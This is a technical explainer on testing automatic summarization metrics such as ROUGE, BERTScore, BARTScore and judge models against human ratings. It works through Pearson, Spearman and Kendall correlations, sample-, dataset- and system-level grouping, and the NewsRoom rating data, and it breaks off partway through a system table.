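# Testing summarization metrics against human judgment on SummEval, NewsRoom and RealSumm: what correlation can and cannot show

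## How a summarization metric is tested against human ratings

An automatic summarization metric scores a summary without anyone having to read it. Some metrics count the words the summary shares with one that a person wrote, and others use a language model to rate it. Developers rely on these scores because human evaluation is slow and expensive, so they need evidence that high-scoring summaries are ones readers would call good. That evidence is nearly always a correlation. People rate a set of summaries, the metric scores the same set, and a coefficient measures how closely the scores agree with the ratings. Researchers call this test meta-evaluation. For English news, much of it uses three collections of rated summaries: NewsRoom (2018), SummEval (2020) and RealSumm (2020).

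Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that a traditional metric measures how similar a generated text is to a human-written one, on the assumption that greater similarity means better quality. If the assumption holds, the scores should track human judgment, and researchers usually check this by correlating the scores with human ratings.

### From articles to one number

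The test starts with a set of news articles and a set of systems that summarize them. A system can be anything from a large neural network to a rule such as "copy the first three sentences". Extractive systems copy passages from the article, while abstractive systems write new sentences. Every system summarizes every article, so 100 articles and 20 systems yield 2,000 summaries.

A panel of raters, perhaps three experts or five paid crowdworkers, then judges each summary. They often give separate marks from 1 to 5 for several quality dimensions, such as coherence or fluency, and the researchers average the marks over the panel. The metric scores the same 2,000 summaries. This produces one table of human scores and one of metric scores, both with a row for each article and a column for each system. A correlation coefficient reduces the two tables to one number. Researchers commonly group the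 scores in one of three ways before correlating them, and the choice can change the coefficient considerably. The coefficient also has sampling error, since other articles or systems would have given a somewhat different value.

The metric does not have to use the raters' scale. A coefficient of 1 means that the metric's scores rise with the ratings, which can happen even if every score lies between 0.85 and 0.90.

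Since the ratings serve as the standard, it matters whether the raters agree with one another. The usual gauge is Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement between scores that different raters gave to the same summary with the disagreement one would expect by chance, that is, between scores drawn at random from the whole pile:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

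Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and can fall below 0 when they systematically contradict each other. For numerical marks, researchers commonly measure disagreement by the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. If the squared difference averages 0.6 between marks for the same summary and 2.0 between marks drawn at random from all the summaries, alpha is 1 − 0.6/2.0 = 0.7. When all the summaries are about equally good, randomly drawn marks also lie close together, which makes the denominator small, so alpha can be low even if the raters seldom differ by more than a point. A high alpha shows only that the raters are consistent (reliability), and they could still all be measuring the wrong thing (a problem of validity).

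### Where the practice and the articles came from

Researchers learned to test summarization metrics this way at shared tasks, where organizers give every team the same documents and assessors judge the resulting summaries. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC) ran such tasks from 2001. Slides by Lin (2004) describe DUC as part of TIDES, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, with tasks that ranged from headlines for single articles to summaries of groups of documents. The slides list two automatic scores for judging machine translation, but the corresponding line for summarization reads only "Auto evaluation?" Lin created the metric ROUGE to fill this gap and tested it against the human judgments from DUC 2001 to 2003.

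The Text Analysis Conference (TAC) ran summarization tasks from 2008 to 2011 and again in 2014. Its human judgments remained the standard data for testing new metrics long after the systems they rated had fallen out of use. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RealSumm, gives reasons to distrust them. Peyrard found in 2019 that most TAC summaries were worse than those modern systems produce, and that metrics disagree strongly with each other in the higher range where modern systems fall. Rankel and colleagues found in 2013 that ROUGE's correlation with TAC ratings drops when only the best systems are considered. A metric might therefore be able to tell poor summaries from passable ones but be of little use in telling passable ones from good ones. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) raises the same concern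 about the old data. Both teams then collected new human judgments of recent neural systems.

The articles came from the CNN/DailyMail corpus, then the standard collection for training and comparing summarizers. It was created in 2015 as a reading-comprehension dataset. In 2016, other researchers adapted it for summarization by treating the bullet-point highlights that accompany each story as its summary. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, note that the articles' own authors wrote these highlights. The test portion has 11,490 articles, each with a single reference summary, a human-written summary used for comparison.

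A single reference per article gives a metric little to compare a summary against. When Kryściński and colleagues had people summarize 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had drawn on, at least three of the five annotators agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per article, out of 16.6. So a summary can differ from the reference simply because its writer found something else important. Some references also contain text left over from web scraping, such as links to other stories. In the same paper, Kryściński and colleagues report flaws of this kind in about 4 percent of the test set's references.

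### The metrics

Reference-based metrics compare the summary being scored with a reference summary, while reference-free metrics compare it with the source article or score it on its own.

ROUGE measures the word overlap between a summary and a reference. ROUGE-1 uses single words (unigrams), ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", the sentence "consumers prefer imported cars" contains one of its four words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.25, while "people like visiting places abroad" contains two and scores 0.5.

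The three sentences come from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), which uses them to show how word-matching scores can be wrong for paraphrases. The BERTScore metric replaces exact matching with similarity of meaning. The language model BERT turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on its context. The metric then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Averaging the highest similarities over the reference's tokens gives recall, and averaging them over the summary's tokens gives precision. The usual final score, F1, combines the two.

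*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) also compares vectors, but it matches the texts as wholes. It gives each word a weight, with rarer words weighing more, and finds the way to move one text's weight onto the other's that minimizes the total of weight multiplied by the distance between vectors. A word's weight can be split among several words in the other text, whereas BERTScore matches each token only to its nearest counterpart.

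*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) measures how likely a language model is to produce one text given another. The first text is fed to the model BART, and the score is the average log-probability that BART assigns to the tokens of the second. The score can be computed from article to summary, which needs no reference, or between a reference and the summary in either direction. Yuan and colleagues choose the direction to suit what the human raters judged, so "BARTScore" can refer to different calculations on different datasets.

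A judge model is a language model that a researcher prompts to rate summaries. The researcher might give it the article, the summary and a definition of coherence, then ask for a mark from 1 to 5. It can work with or without a reference. According to Oliva and colleagues, judge models often agree with people better than older metrics do, though their marks can shift when the prompt is reworded, even if it still asks about the same quality.

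The correlations reported for a new metric when it is introduced are hard to compare with those reported for other metrics. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on machine translations and image captions but not on summaries, while Yuan and colleagues included RealSumm, SummEval and NewsRoom in their tests of BARTScore. Using the same datasets removes one source of difference, but the choice of correlation coefficient is another.

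### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

In this invented example, five systems summarize the same article, two raters score each summary from 1 to 5, and a metric scores each summary from 0 to 100. Summaries B and C tie in the human ratings, so each gets a rank of 2.5, the average of ranks 2 and 3.

| Summary | Mean human rating | Rank | Metric score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
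| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 38 | 3 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.5 | 42 | 4 |
| D | 3.5 | 4 | 36 | 2 |
| E | 4.5 | 5 | 54 | 5 |

Pearson's $r$ measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With $h_i$ for the human rating of summary $i$, $m_i$ for its metric score, and bars for means,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \; \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

The mean rating is 3 and the mean metric score is 40. The products of the deviations are 20, 0, 0, −2 and 21, which sum to 39. The squared deviations sum to 6.5 for the ratings and 320 for the metric, so $r = 39/\sqrt{6.5 \times 320} \approx 0.86$.

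Spearman's $\rho$ is the same formula applied to ranks:

$$\rho = r\big(\mathrm{rank}(h), \mathrm{rank}(m)\big)$$

Here it comes to $6.5/\sqrt{9.5 \times 10} \approx 0.67$.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs. Five summaries make ten pairs. A pair is concordant if the metric and the raters put the same summary ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. Among the variants of tau, tau-b is the one that standard software commonly computes. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, write it as

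$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ count the concordant and discordant pairs, $T_h$ the pairs that tie only in the human ratings and $T_m$ those that tie only in the metric. In the example the metric wrongly puts D below both B and C, so $D = 2$. The pair B–C ties for the raters, so $T_h = 1$ and $T_m = 0$, and the other seven pairs are concordant. That gives $\tau_b = 5/\sqrt{10 \times 9} \approx 0.53$.

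The same metric on the same summaries scores 0.86, 0.67 or 0.53, depending on the coefficient. All three coefficients run from −1 to 1, but a value of 0.5 means something different on each. Pearson's $r$ is the highest here because the metric misorders only summaries with similar ratings and places the clearly worst and clearly best ones correctly. It is also the only coefficient that depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If the metric had given E a score of 94 instead of 54, the ranks, $\rho$ and $\tau_b$ would stay the same, but $r$ would fall to 0.74.

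Machine translation researchers still disagree about this choice after nearly two decades. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) recount the history in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. The organizers of the field's yearly metrics competition used Spearman from 2007 to 2013 because it requires fewer assumptions about the data, then switched to Pearson because Spearman ignores how far apart two misordered systems are in quality. In 2021 they adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric orders as the raters do, partly because a few outlying systems could dominate Pearson. Pairwise accuracy drew the same complaint as Spearman, that it ignores the size of the differences between systems.

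Pairwise accuracy is Kendall's tau on another scale, and the link makes tau the easiest of the three to read. If there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant. Write $w$ for the share of pairs the metric gets wrong. The share it gets right is $1 - w$, and tau is the difference between the two:

$$\tau = (1 - w) - w = 1 - 2w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{1 - \tau}{2}$$

A tau of 0.8 therefore means that the metric misorders one pair in ten, a tau of 0.5 one in four, and a tau of 0.2 two in five. Random guessing would misorder half. If the raters in the example had slightly preferred C to B, there would be no tie, eight pairs would be concordant and two discordant, and tau would be 0.6, which converts to exactly the 20 percent of pairs that the metric misorders. With the tie, tau is 0.53, which converts to 24 percent, although the metric still misorders only two of the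 ten pairs. The conversion is approximate when there are ties and can be poor when there are many.

Ties are common when raters give whole marks, and judge models produce many of them. Deutsch and colleagues found that a metric that prompts GPT-4 to score translations tied between 47 and 70 percent of pairs, depending on the languages, compared with at most 1.3 percent for a metric trained to output decimal scores. Tau-b gives no direct credit for matching the raters' ties. In a six-item example from Deutsch and colleagues, the human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. A metric that reproduces all the ties and swaps only the top two items gets a tau-b of 0.78. Another metric ranks the items 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which imposes an order on the four that the raters scored equally, and it gets 0.77. If ties count as something to predict, the first metric gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong and the second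 gets six wrong. If a metric gives every summary the same score, all three coefficients are undefined because their denominators are zero.

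## Sample-level, dataset-level and system-level correlation

The five summaries in the example above all came from one article. With many articles, the correlation also depends on how researchers group the scores. Suppose there are $n$ articles and $J$ systems, where $h_{ij}$ is the mean human rating of system $j$'s summary of article $i$ and $m_{ij}$ is its metric score. The formulas use Pearson's $r$, but Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient would also work.

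Sample-level correlation takes one article at a time. It correlates the scores of that article's $J$ summaries and then averages the $n$ coefficients:

$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r\big((h_{i1},\dots,h_{iJ}),\,(m_{i1},\dots,m_{iJ})\big)$$

Sample-level correlation measures how well the metric ranks summaries of the same article by quality. A developer who generates ten candidate summaries of a story and keeps the highest-scoring one depends on this ranking.

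Dataset-level correlation ignores the grid and pools all $n \times J$ summaries:

$$r_{\text{dataset}} = r\big((h_{11},\dots,h_{nJ}),\,(m_{11},\dots,m_{nJ})\big)$$

Dataset-level correlation helps show whether a score indicates the same quality from one article to the next. A news site that holds back every summary scoring below 70 needs this consistency, because it applies the same cutoff to summaries of different stories.

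System-level correlation first averages each system's scores over all articles, then correlates the $J$ pairs of averages:

$$r_{\text{system}} = r\big((\bar h_{\cdot 1},\dots,\bar h_{\cdot J}),\,(\bar m_{\cdot 1},\dots,\bar m_{\cdot J})\big), \qquad \bar h_{\cdot j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{ij}$$

with $\bar m_{\cdot j}$ defined in the same way. It concerns which system is better, which is what researchers usually want to know when they present a new summarizer.

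A less common grouping correlates metric scores with human scores across articles for each system separately, then averages the correlations over systems. It suits people who run a single system and want to find its weak outputs. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) tests metrics this way on one system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

### One metric, −1 and +0.63

In this invented example, three systems summarize three articles. Each cell lists the scores of systems 1, 2 and 3 in order.

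| Article | Human ratings | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 12, 11, 10 | 31, 32, 33 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 22, 21, 20 | 21, 22, 23 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 32, 31, 30 | 11, 12, 13 |
| System average | 2, 3, 4 | 22, 21, 20 | 21, 22, 23 |

Metric X ranks the summaries of every article in the reverse of the human order. Its Pearson correlation is −1 on each article, so its sample-level correlation is −1. The system averages are also reversed, and the system-level correlation is −1 too, but the dataset-level correlation is about +0.63.

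Metric Y's correlations have the opposite signs. It ranks each article's summaries and the systems perfectly, so its sample-level and system-level correlations are both +1, but its dataset-level correlation is about −0.63. Anyone who chose between the two metrics by dataset-level correlation would pick X, which ranks the worst summary of every article and the worst system first.

The cause is that scores vary for two reasons. Some articles have higher scores than others, whichever system wrote the summary, and some summaries have higher scores than other summaries of the same article. Let $\bar h_i$ and $\bar m_i$ be the averages for article $i$, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ the averages over the whole grid. The sum of products in the numerator of Pearson's formula then splits exactly into a between-article part and a within-article part:

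$$\sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-\bar h)(m_{ij}-\bar m) = \underbrace{J\sum_{i}(\bar h_i-\bar h)(\bar m_i-\bar m)}_{\text{between articles}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-\bar h_i)(m_{ij}-\bar m_i)}_{\text{within articles}}$$

For metric X, the between-article part is 60, because both the ratings and the metric scores rise from A to C. The within-article part is −6, so the total is 54. The squared deviations of the ratings sum to 6 between articles and 6 within, and those of the metric sum to 600 between and 6 within. The coefficient is therefore $54/\sqrt{12 \times 606} \approx 0.63$.

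More generally, let $b_h$ and $b_m$ be the shares of the squared deviations that lie between articles. Then

$$r_{\text{dataset}} = \sqrt{b_h b_m}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_h)(1-b_m)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ correlates the article averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ correlates the deviations from them. For metric X, $b_h$ is 0.5 and $b_m$ is 0.99, so the between-article correlation of +1 gets a weight of 0.70 and the within-article correlation of −1 gets a weight of 0.07.

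Sample-level and system-level correlation leave out differences in average score between articles. Adding 50 to all of metric X's scores on article A would keep the order and spacing of that article's summaries the same and raise every system's average by the same amount, so only the dataset-level correlation would change.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, describe the same effect in terms of pairs. They prove that Pearson's coefficient is the same whether it is computed on a set of scores or on the differences between all pairs of those scores. Pooling therefore includes differences between outputs for different inputs. SummEval has 100 articles and 16 systems, which gives 1,279,200 pairs of summaries, but only 12,000 pairs, under 1 percent, compare two summaries of the same article.

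### Metrics that see only the source text

Experiments in machine translation show that the between-article part can be large in practice. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) introduces sentinel metrics, which lack information that any sound metric would need. One predicts the human rating of a translation from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, regardless of quality.

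On Chinese-to-English data from the field's 2023 metrics competition, this sentinel ranked fourth by pooled Pearson correlation, above COMET, a widely used trained metric, and GEMBA-MQM, a judge model based on GPT-4. When Perrella and colleagues correlated scores within each source text instead, the sentinel dropped to joint last and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to joint first. DiIanni and Deutsch found a similar pattern in English-to-German data from 2024. A source-only sentinel had a pooled correlation of 0.262, compared with 0.201 for BERTScore, but its correlation within source texts was 0.

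The sentinel does well under pooling because some sentences are harder to translate than others. Perrella and colleagues give the example of a metric that lowers its score whenever a translation contains many names. If sentences full of names are hard to translate, this metric will correlate with human ratings across sentences, even though the names come from the source sentence and aren't translation errors. Metrics trained on human ratings can learn such shortcuts. The same can happen in summarization when some articles are harder to summarize than others, and Bhandari and colleagues chose articles of varying difficulty for RealSumm.

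Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping by source text, but they acknowledge that only pooling tests whether a metric measures quality in absolute terms. A metric can have a sample-level correlation of 1 and still score the summaries of one article around 30 and equally good summaries of another around 80, which would make the news site's cutoff useless. A high dataset-level correlation is necessary for that use but not sufficient, because a metric can achieve it partly by detecting which articles are difficult. The sample-level correlation is therefore needed as well.

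DiIanni and Deutsch propose Pairwise Difference Pearson, which pools score differences from the whole dataset but compares only outputs for the same input. When every system has summarized every article, it is algebraically the same as $r_{\text{within}}$ above. Both source-only and reference-only sentinels score 0 on it.

### How averaging cancels noise

Sample-level and system-level correlation can also differ widely. Suppose only articles A and B are used, and a third metric scores their summaries 2, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 2 respectively. Its correlation with the human ratings is 0.5 on each article, so the sample-level correlation is 0.5. The system averages are 1.5, 2 and 2.5 for the metric and 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 for the raters. Plotted against each other, these averages lie on a straight line with positive slope, so the system-level correlation is 1.

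This happens because the within-article part itself has two components. A summary can score above its article's average because its system is good in general or because of something particular to that summary. The metric's deviations from the article averages are 0, −1, 1 on A and −1, 1, 0 on B. Averaged over the two articles, they give the systems' general standing, which is −0.5, 0, 0.5. Subtracting this leaves remainders of 0.5, −1, 0.5 on A and −0.5, 1, −0.5 on B, which make up three quarters of the metric's squared deviations within articles. The sample-level calculation includes these remainders, but they cancel in the system averages.

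A metric's errors on individual summaries partly cancel when its scores are averaged over many articles. If the errors are independent from article to article, averaging over 100 articles divides their standard deviation by ten. A metric can therefore compare systems well even if it scores single summaries poorly. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, report average correlations over 30 sets of human ratings, most of them for texts other than summaries. A judge model based on GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.93 at system level but only 0.39 across the outputs of a single system. ROUGE-1 reached 0.53 at system level and −0.02 across a single system's outputs. Averaging does not reduce an error that recurs on every article, such as a constant preference for one system's long summaries.

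Several earlier studies also found that metrics compare systems better than they compare single texts, and Oliva and colleagues list this among the recurring findings in their review. But for the extractive systems in RealSumm, Bhandari and colleagues found that most metrics compare summaries better than they compare systems, and MoverScore's system-level correlation was only about 0.1. This can happen when the systems are close in average quality, because their averages then differ by little more than the noise that remains after averaging, while individual articles may still have clearly better and worse summaries.

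### Articles without a correlation, and the averaging of the rest

Sample-level correlation is computed for each article and then averaged, but it is undefined for some articles because the raters or the metric gave all their summaries the same score. Software returns "not a number" (NaN) for these articles, and researchers usually drop them from the average.

Leaving articles with undefined correlations out of the average lets a developer raise a metric's average correlation without improving the metric. Suppose its correlations on three articles are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.3, which average 0.3. If the developer rounds the scores so coarsely that all the summaries of the third article tie, that article drops out and the average doubles to 0.6. Deutsch and colleagues (2023) showed this effect on real data by sorting the decimal scores of Metric-X, one of the two best metrics in the 2022 translation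 competition, into a small number of equal-width bins. Its average correlation rose by a large margin, while the number of source texts with a defined correlation fell.

Counting undefined cases as 0 would close the loophole but would penalize a metric for giving equal scores to summaries that the raters also scored equally. This matters for SummEval, where most summaries get high marks for consistency and fluency. Gao and colleagues report a tie ratio of 0.67 for its consistency ratings and 0.53 for fluency, compared with 0.10 for coherence. A sample-level correlation is easier to interpret if the paper also states how many articles it includes.

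Averaging the remaining coefficients is standard practice in summarization, but *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) points out that correlation coefficients are not additive. The average is not strictly a correlation, and it is unclear whether the textbook formula for a correlation's confidence interval applies to it.

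The average also gives every article the same weight. An article whose summaries all have ratings between 4.67 and 5 counts as much as one whose ratings run from 1 to 5. DiIanni and Deutsch describe the extreme case, in which every output is perfect except for one with a trivial error, and that error determines the whole coefficient. Their pooled measure reduces this problem by giving more weight to articles with larger differences, but a single extreme score can then distort the result for the entire dataset.

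Small differences in average human ratings may not reflect real differences in quality. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of SummEval summaries again in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*. For pairs with average ratings one full point apart, such as 1 and 2, the new judgments agreed with the old order 88 percent of the time. For pairs whose averages were a whole number and the adjacent fraction, such as 1 and 4/3, they agreed only 42 percent of the time.

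### One name for different calculations

The terms sample-level and dataset-level follow *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) and *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Other papers use other names, and "summary-level" is the most likely to mislead because its meaning varies between papers. Bhandari and colleagues use it for the average of per-article correlations, while *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) uses it for one correlation over all the summaries.

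| Calculation | Names |
|---|---|
| Correlate within each article, then average over articles | Sample-level (Fu, Wang, Lawrence); summary-level (Bhandari, Deutsch 2021); input-level (Gao); group-by-item (Deutsch 2023) |
| Correlate all summaries at once | Dataset-level (Fu, Wang); summary-level (Lawrence); global (Gao, DiIanni); no grouping (Deutsch 2023, Perrella) |
| Correlate within each system, then average over systems | Item-level (Gao); group-by-system (Deutsch 2023); system grouping (Perrella) |
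| Average over articles, then correlate the systems | System-level (all who use it) |

"Item" is also ambiguous, since Gao and Deutsch use it for opposite groupings. In machine translation, "segment-level" can mean any of the first three calculations. Current work still mixes these terms. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) calls the per-input average "sample-level" but writes it as $r_{sum}$, the symbol for "summary-level". Only the formula shows which calculation a paper used, and Gao and colleagues note that some papers don't describe their grouping clearly.

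Researchers often choose the level they report by habit. Fu and colleagues used sample-level correlation for summaries and dataset-level correlation for dialogue because earlier papers had done so. The translation competition pooled all scores in 2021, used three groupings in 2022 and went back to pooling in 2023.

### Twelve measures compared

Gao and colleagues compared these options systematically by crossing the four groupings in the table with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall, which gave 12 correlation measures. They used six datasets: SummEval, one of machine translation, two of story generation, one of dialogue and one of text written from structured data. They did not use NewsRoom or RealSumm. Treating each quality dimension and subset separately gave 30 sets of human ratings.

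They scored all the texts with 32 metrics. Fourteen were conventional, including ROUGE, BERTScore, MoverScore and BARTScore. The other 18 were LLM judges, one for each combination of three OpenAI models, three rating scales (1–5, 1–10 and 0–100) and two ways of sampling the answer. On SummEval, no two of the 12 correlation measures ranked the 32 metrics identically, and changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing only the coefficient.

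Gao and colleagues' first criterion was discriminative power, meaning how readily a measure detects a difference between two metrics. They ran a permutation test on each of the 496 pairs of metrics. Each of the test's 1,000 repetitions swaps the two metrics' scores on randomly chosen texts and recalculates the difference between their correlations. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the shuffled difference exceeds the real one. They averaged the p-values over all pairs, so a lower average means greater discriminative power.

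The second criterion was ranking consistency. They split the inputs at random into two halves, ranked the metrics on each half and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. The consistency score is the average tau over 1,000 splits, and higher is better. Each cell below gives discriminative power first and consistency second.

| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-level | 0.107 / 0.774 | 0.118 / 0.770 | 0.125 / 0.753 |
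| Sample-level | 0.128 / 0.768 | 0.150 / 0.738 | 0.149 / 0.739 |
| System-level | 0.136 / 0.698 | 0.339 / 0.485 | 0.381 / 0.486 |
| Within each system | 0.168 / 0.653 | 0.180 / 0.643 | 0.192 / 0.618 |

Pooled Pearson came first on both criteria. Gao and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation, but much of the result is probably due to how much information each measure uses. On SummEval, a pooled coefficient uses 1,600 points, a per-article coefficient uses 16, and a system-level coefficient uses 16 averages. Pearson also uses the size of the gaps between scores. With only five or six systems, a rank correlation of system averages can take few distinct values, and swapping one pair changes it a lot.

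The third criterion was sensitivity to score granularity, the number of different values a score can take. Three raters using a scale from 1 to 5 can produce 13 different averages. A judge model that answers once on the same scale can produce only five values, but averaging several answers gives more. Gao and colleagues reasoned that agreement with people should improve as a judge's granularity approaches that of the raters. They varied the number of answers from one to ten on SummEval and the translation data, and also ran simulations. Most measures rose as expected, but those that used system-level grouping or Kendall's tau hardly changed, which Gao and colleagues count against them. The flat result may be harmless for system-level grouping, because extra answers mainly reduce noise in single scores, and averaging over 100 articles has already removed most of that noise.

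Overall, pooled Pearson ranks metrics only slightly more consistently than sample-level Pearson (0.774 against 0.768). On SummEval, it does so only for the consistency dimension, while sample-level Pearson ranks metrics more consistently for coherence (0.901 against 0.843), fluency and relevance. The overall averages are also weighted toward data with few systems. Twenty of the 30 sets have only five or six, and a correlation over five outputs is bound to be erratic.

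A more basic objection is that the first two criteria measure reliability, not validity. If a hundred articles were scored like A, B and C in the earlier example, pooled Pearson would put metric X above metric Y in practically every random half, and the permutation test would find a clear difference. Pooled Pearson would therefore do very well on both criteria, even though X always picks the worst system. Sample-level Pearson would do just as well while putting Y above X. The two criteria can't be used to choose between these correlations, because the choice depends on what the metric is for.

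Gao and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the scenario and the research goal. They also mention a fifth grouping, which averages each article's scores over all systems and correlates the article averages. They leave it out because it may reflect only how difficult the inputs are. However, pooled Pearson includes this correlation, $r_{\text{between}}$, as one of its two parts.

### Measures built for a particular use

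Some of the same researchers took up this objection a year later. Hu and colleagues write that the 2024 comparison covered only stability, and they propose separate tests for two abilities. The first is assigning a text to the right quality level, which matters when filtering training data. They measure it with weighted kappa, a statistic of agreement beyond chance that penalizes larger errors more. The second is ordering texts of neighboring quality, which matters when labeling pairs as better and worse. They measure it by the share of such pairs that the metric orders correctly.

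In a trial of seven judge models on SummEval, the best judge depended on the measure. GPT-4 Turbo ranked first on kappa and third on ordering accuracy, while Gemma-2-27B ranked fifth on kappa and first on ordering accuracy. Phi-4 ranked first on Spearman correlation but fifth on ordering accuracy. All the ordering accuracies were between 0.807 and 0.842, so the ranks on that measure reflect small differences.

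Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, start from a different use. They assume that people rate a small sample of outputs, a metric scores a much larger one, and a statistical procedure combines the two to estimate how far apart two systems are. The human ratings correct the metric's bias, and the metric's scores reduce the random error. Their measure, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, estimates how much human rating the metric saves:

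$$\text{PPSR} = \binom{J}{2}^{-1}\sum_{p<q} r\big(h_{ip}-h_{iq},\; m_{ip}-m_{iq}\big)^2$$

For each pair of systems $p$ and $q$, the measure is the squared correlation, across inputs $i$, between the metric's score differences and the human score differences. Because each difference compares two outputs for the same input, anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. A value of 0.4 means that about 40 percent fewer human-rated inputs would give an equally precise comparison. On six translation datasets, the measure separated metrics better and ranked them more stably than existing system-level measures did. Because squaring removes the sign, a high value does not show that the metric agrees with human judgment. A metric whose score differences are negatively correlated with the human ones can still reduce the number of human ratings needed, because the procedure estimates the direction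 of the relationship from the human-rated sample.

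## NewsRoom: seven systems, sixty articles and one outlier

NewsRoom is the oldest of the three collections, and human ratings are a tiny part of it. Its creators gathered 1.3 million articles from 38 news publications, each with a summary that the publication's writers or editors had supplied for search engines and social media. They meant the corpus for training and comparing summarizers, and scored several systems on it with ROUGE. Because ROUGE penalizes systems that paraphrase, they also asked people to rate some of the summaries.

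### Sixty articles and four questions

The rated sample covers 60 articles. NewsRoom's creators divided the corpus into three bands by extractiveness, which depends on how much of a reference summary consists of long passages copied from the article, and took 20 articles from each band. Seven systems summarized every article, producing 420 summaries. Three crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four quality dimensions.

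| Dimension | Question for the raters |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Does the summary capture the article's key points? |
| Relevance | Do the summary's details agree with the article's? |
| Fluency | Are the individual sentences grammatical and well written? |
| Coherence | Do the sentences and phrases make sense together? |

NewsRoom's "relevance" rating is misleadingly named, because it measures agreement with the article. SummEval calls that quality "consistency" and uses "relevance" for the choice of important content. A metric's relevance scores on the two datasets therefore measure different things, even when a paper prints them in the same column.

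The crowdworkers may not have taken the question literally either. One of the systems, TextRank, copies whole sentences from the article, so its details should agree with the article unless a sentence misleads out of context. Yet its average relevance score was 3.92, slightly below the 4.02 of a neural system that writes some of its own text. The difference is small enough to be noise, but a system that copies should have scored close to 5. The raters may have scored their general impression of the summary instead.

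The creators used these ratings to compare systems, but other researchers soon saw that they could also test metrics. Sun and Nenkova (2019), in *The Feasibility of Embedding Based Automatic Evaluation for Single Document Summarization*, reused the 60 articles and the systems' summaries but collected new ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. They added four questions, including one about how much unnecessary content a summary contains, and their results for informativeness and relevance closely matched the original ones. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning*, used the original ratings of all 420 summaries, averaged over the three raters, and this became the usual practice.

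### What the seven systems do

Lede-3 copies the first three sentences of the article. This works well for news, where the main facts usually come first. TextRank scores sentences with a method similar to Google's PageRank and extracts the highest-scoring ones, up to a limit of about 50 words. The creators chose that limit because it gave the highest ROUGE-1 score on the training data.

Abs-N is a neural network that generates its summary word by word and has no mechanism for copying from the article. The three Pointer systems are pointer-generators, which can generate the next word or copy it from the article. They differ only in their training data. Pointer-C was trained on CNN/DailyMail, Pointer-N on all of NewsRoom's training articles, and Pointer-S on a random subset of NewsRoom the same size as the CNN/DailyMail training set.

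Fragments is an oracle, which means that, unlike an ordinary summarizer, it has access to the reference summary. It finds every run of words that the reference shares with the article and joins these runs in the order they appear in the reference. NewsRoom's creators included it to show the highest ROUGE score that copying alone could reach.

Suppose an article reads, "City engineers found cracks in the old bridge on Monday, and the mayor said it will close for repairs until June," and its reference summary is, "The mayor will shut the old bridge until June after engineers found cracks." Only "shut" and "after" are missing from the article, so Fragments produces "The mayor will the old bridge until June engineers found cracks." All 11 of these words are among the reference's 13, so the ROUGE-1 precision is 1, the recall is 0.85 and the F1 is 0.92, although the sentence is ungrammatical and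 hard to follow.

The table gives each system's ROUGE-1 F1, multiplied by 100, and its average human rating over the four dimensions.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lede-3 | 30.49 | 4.08 |
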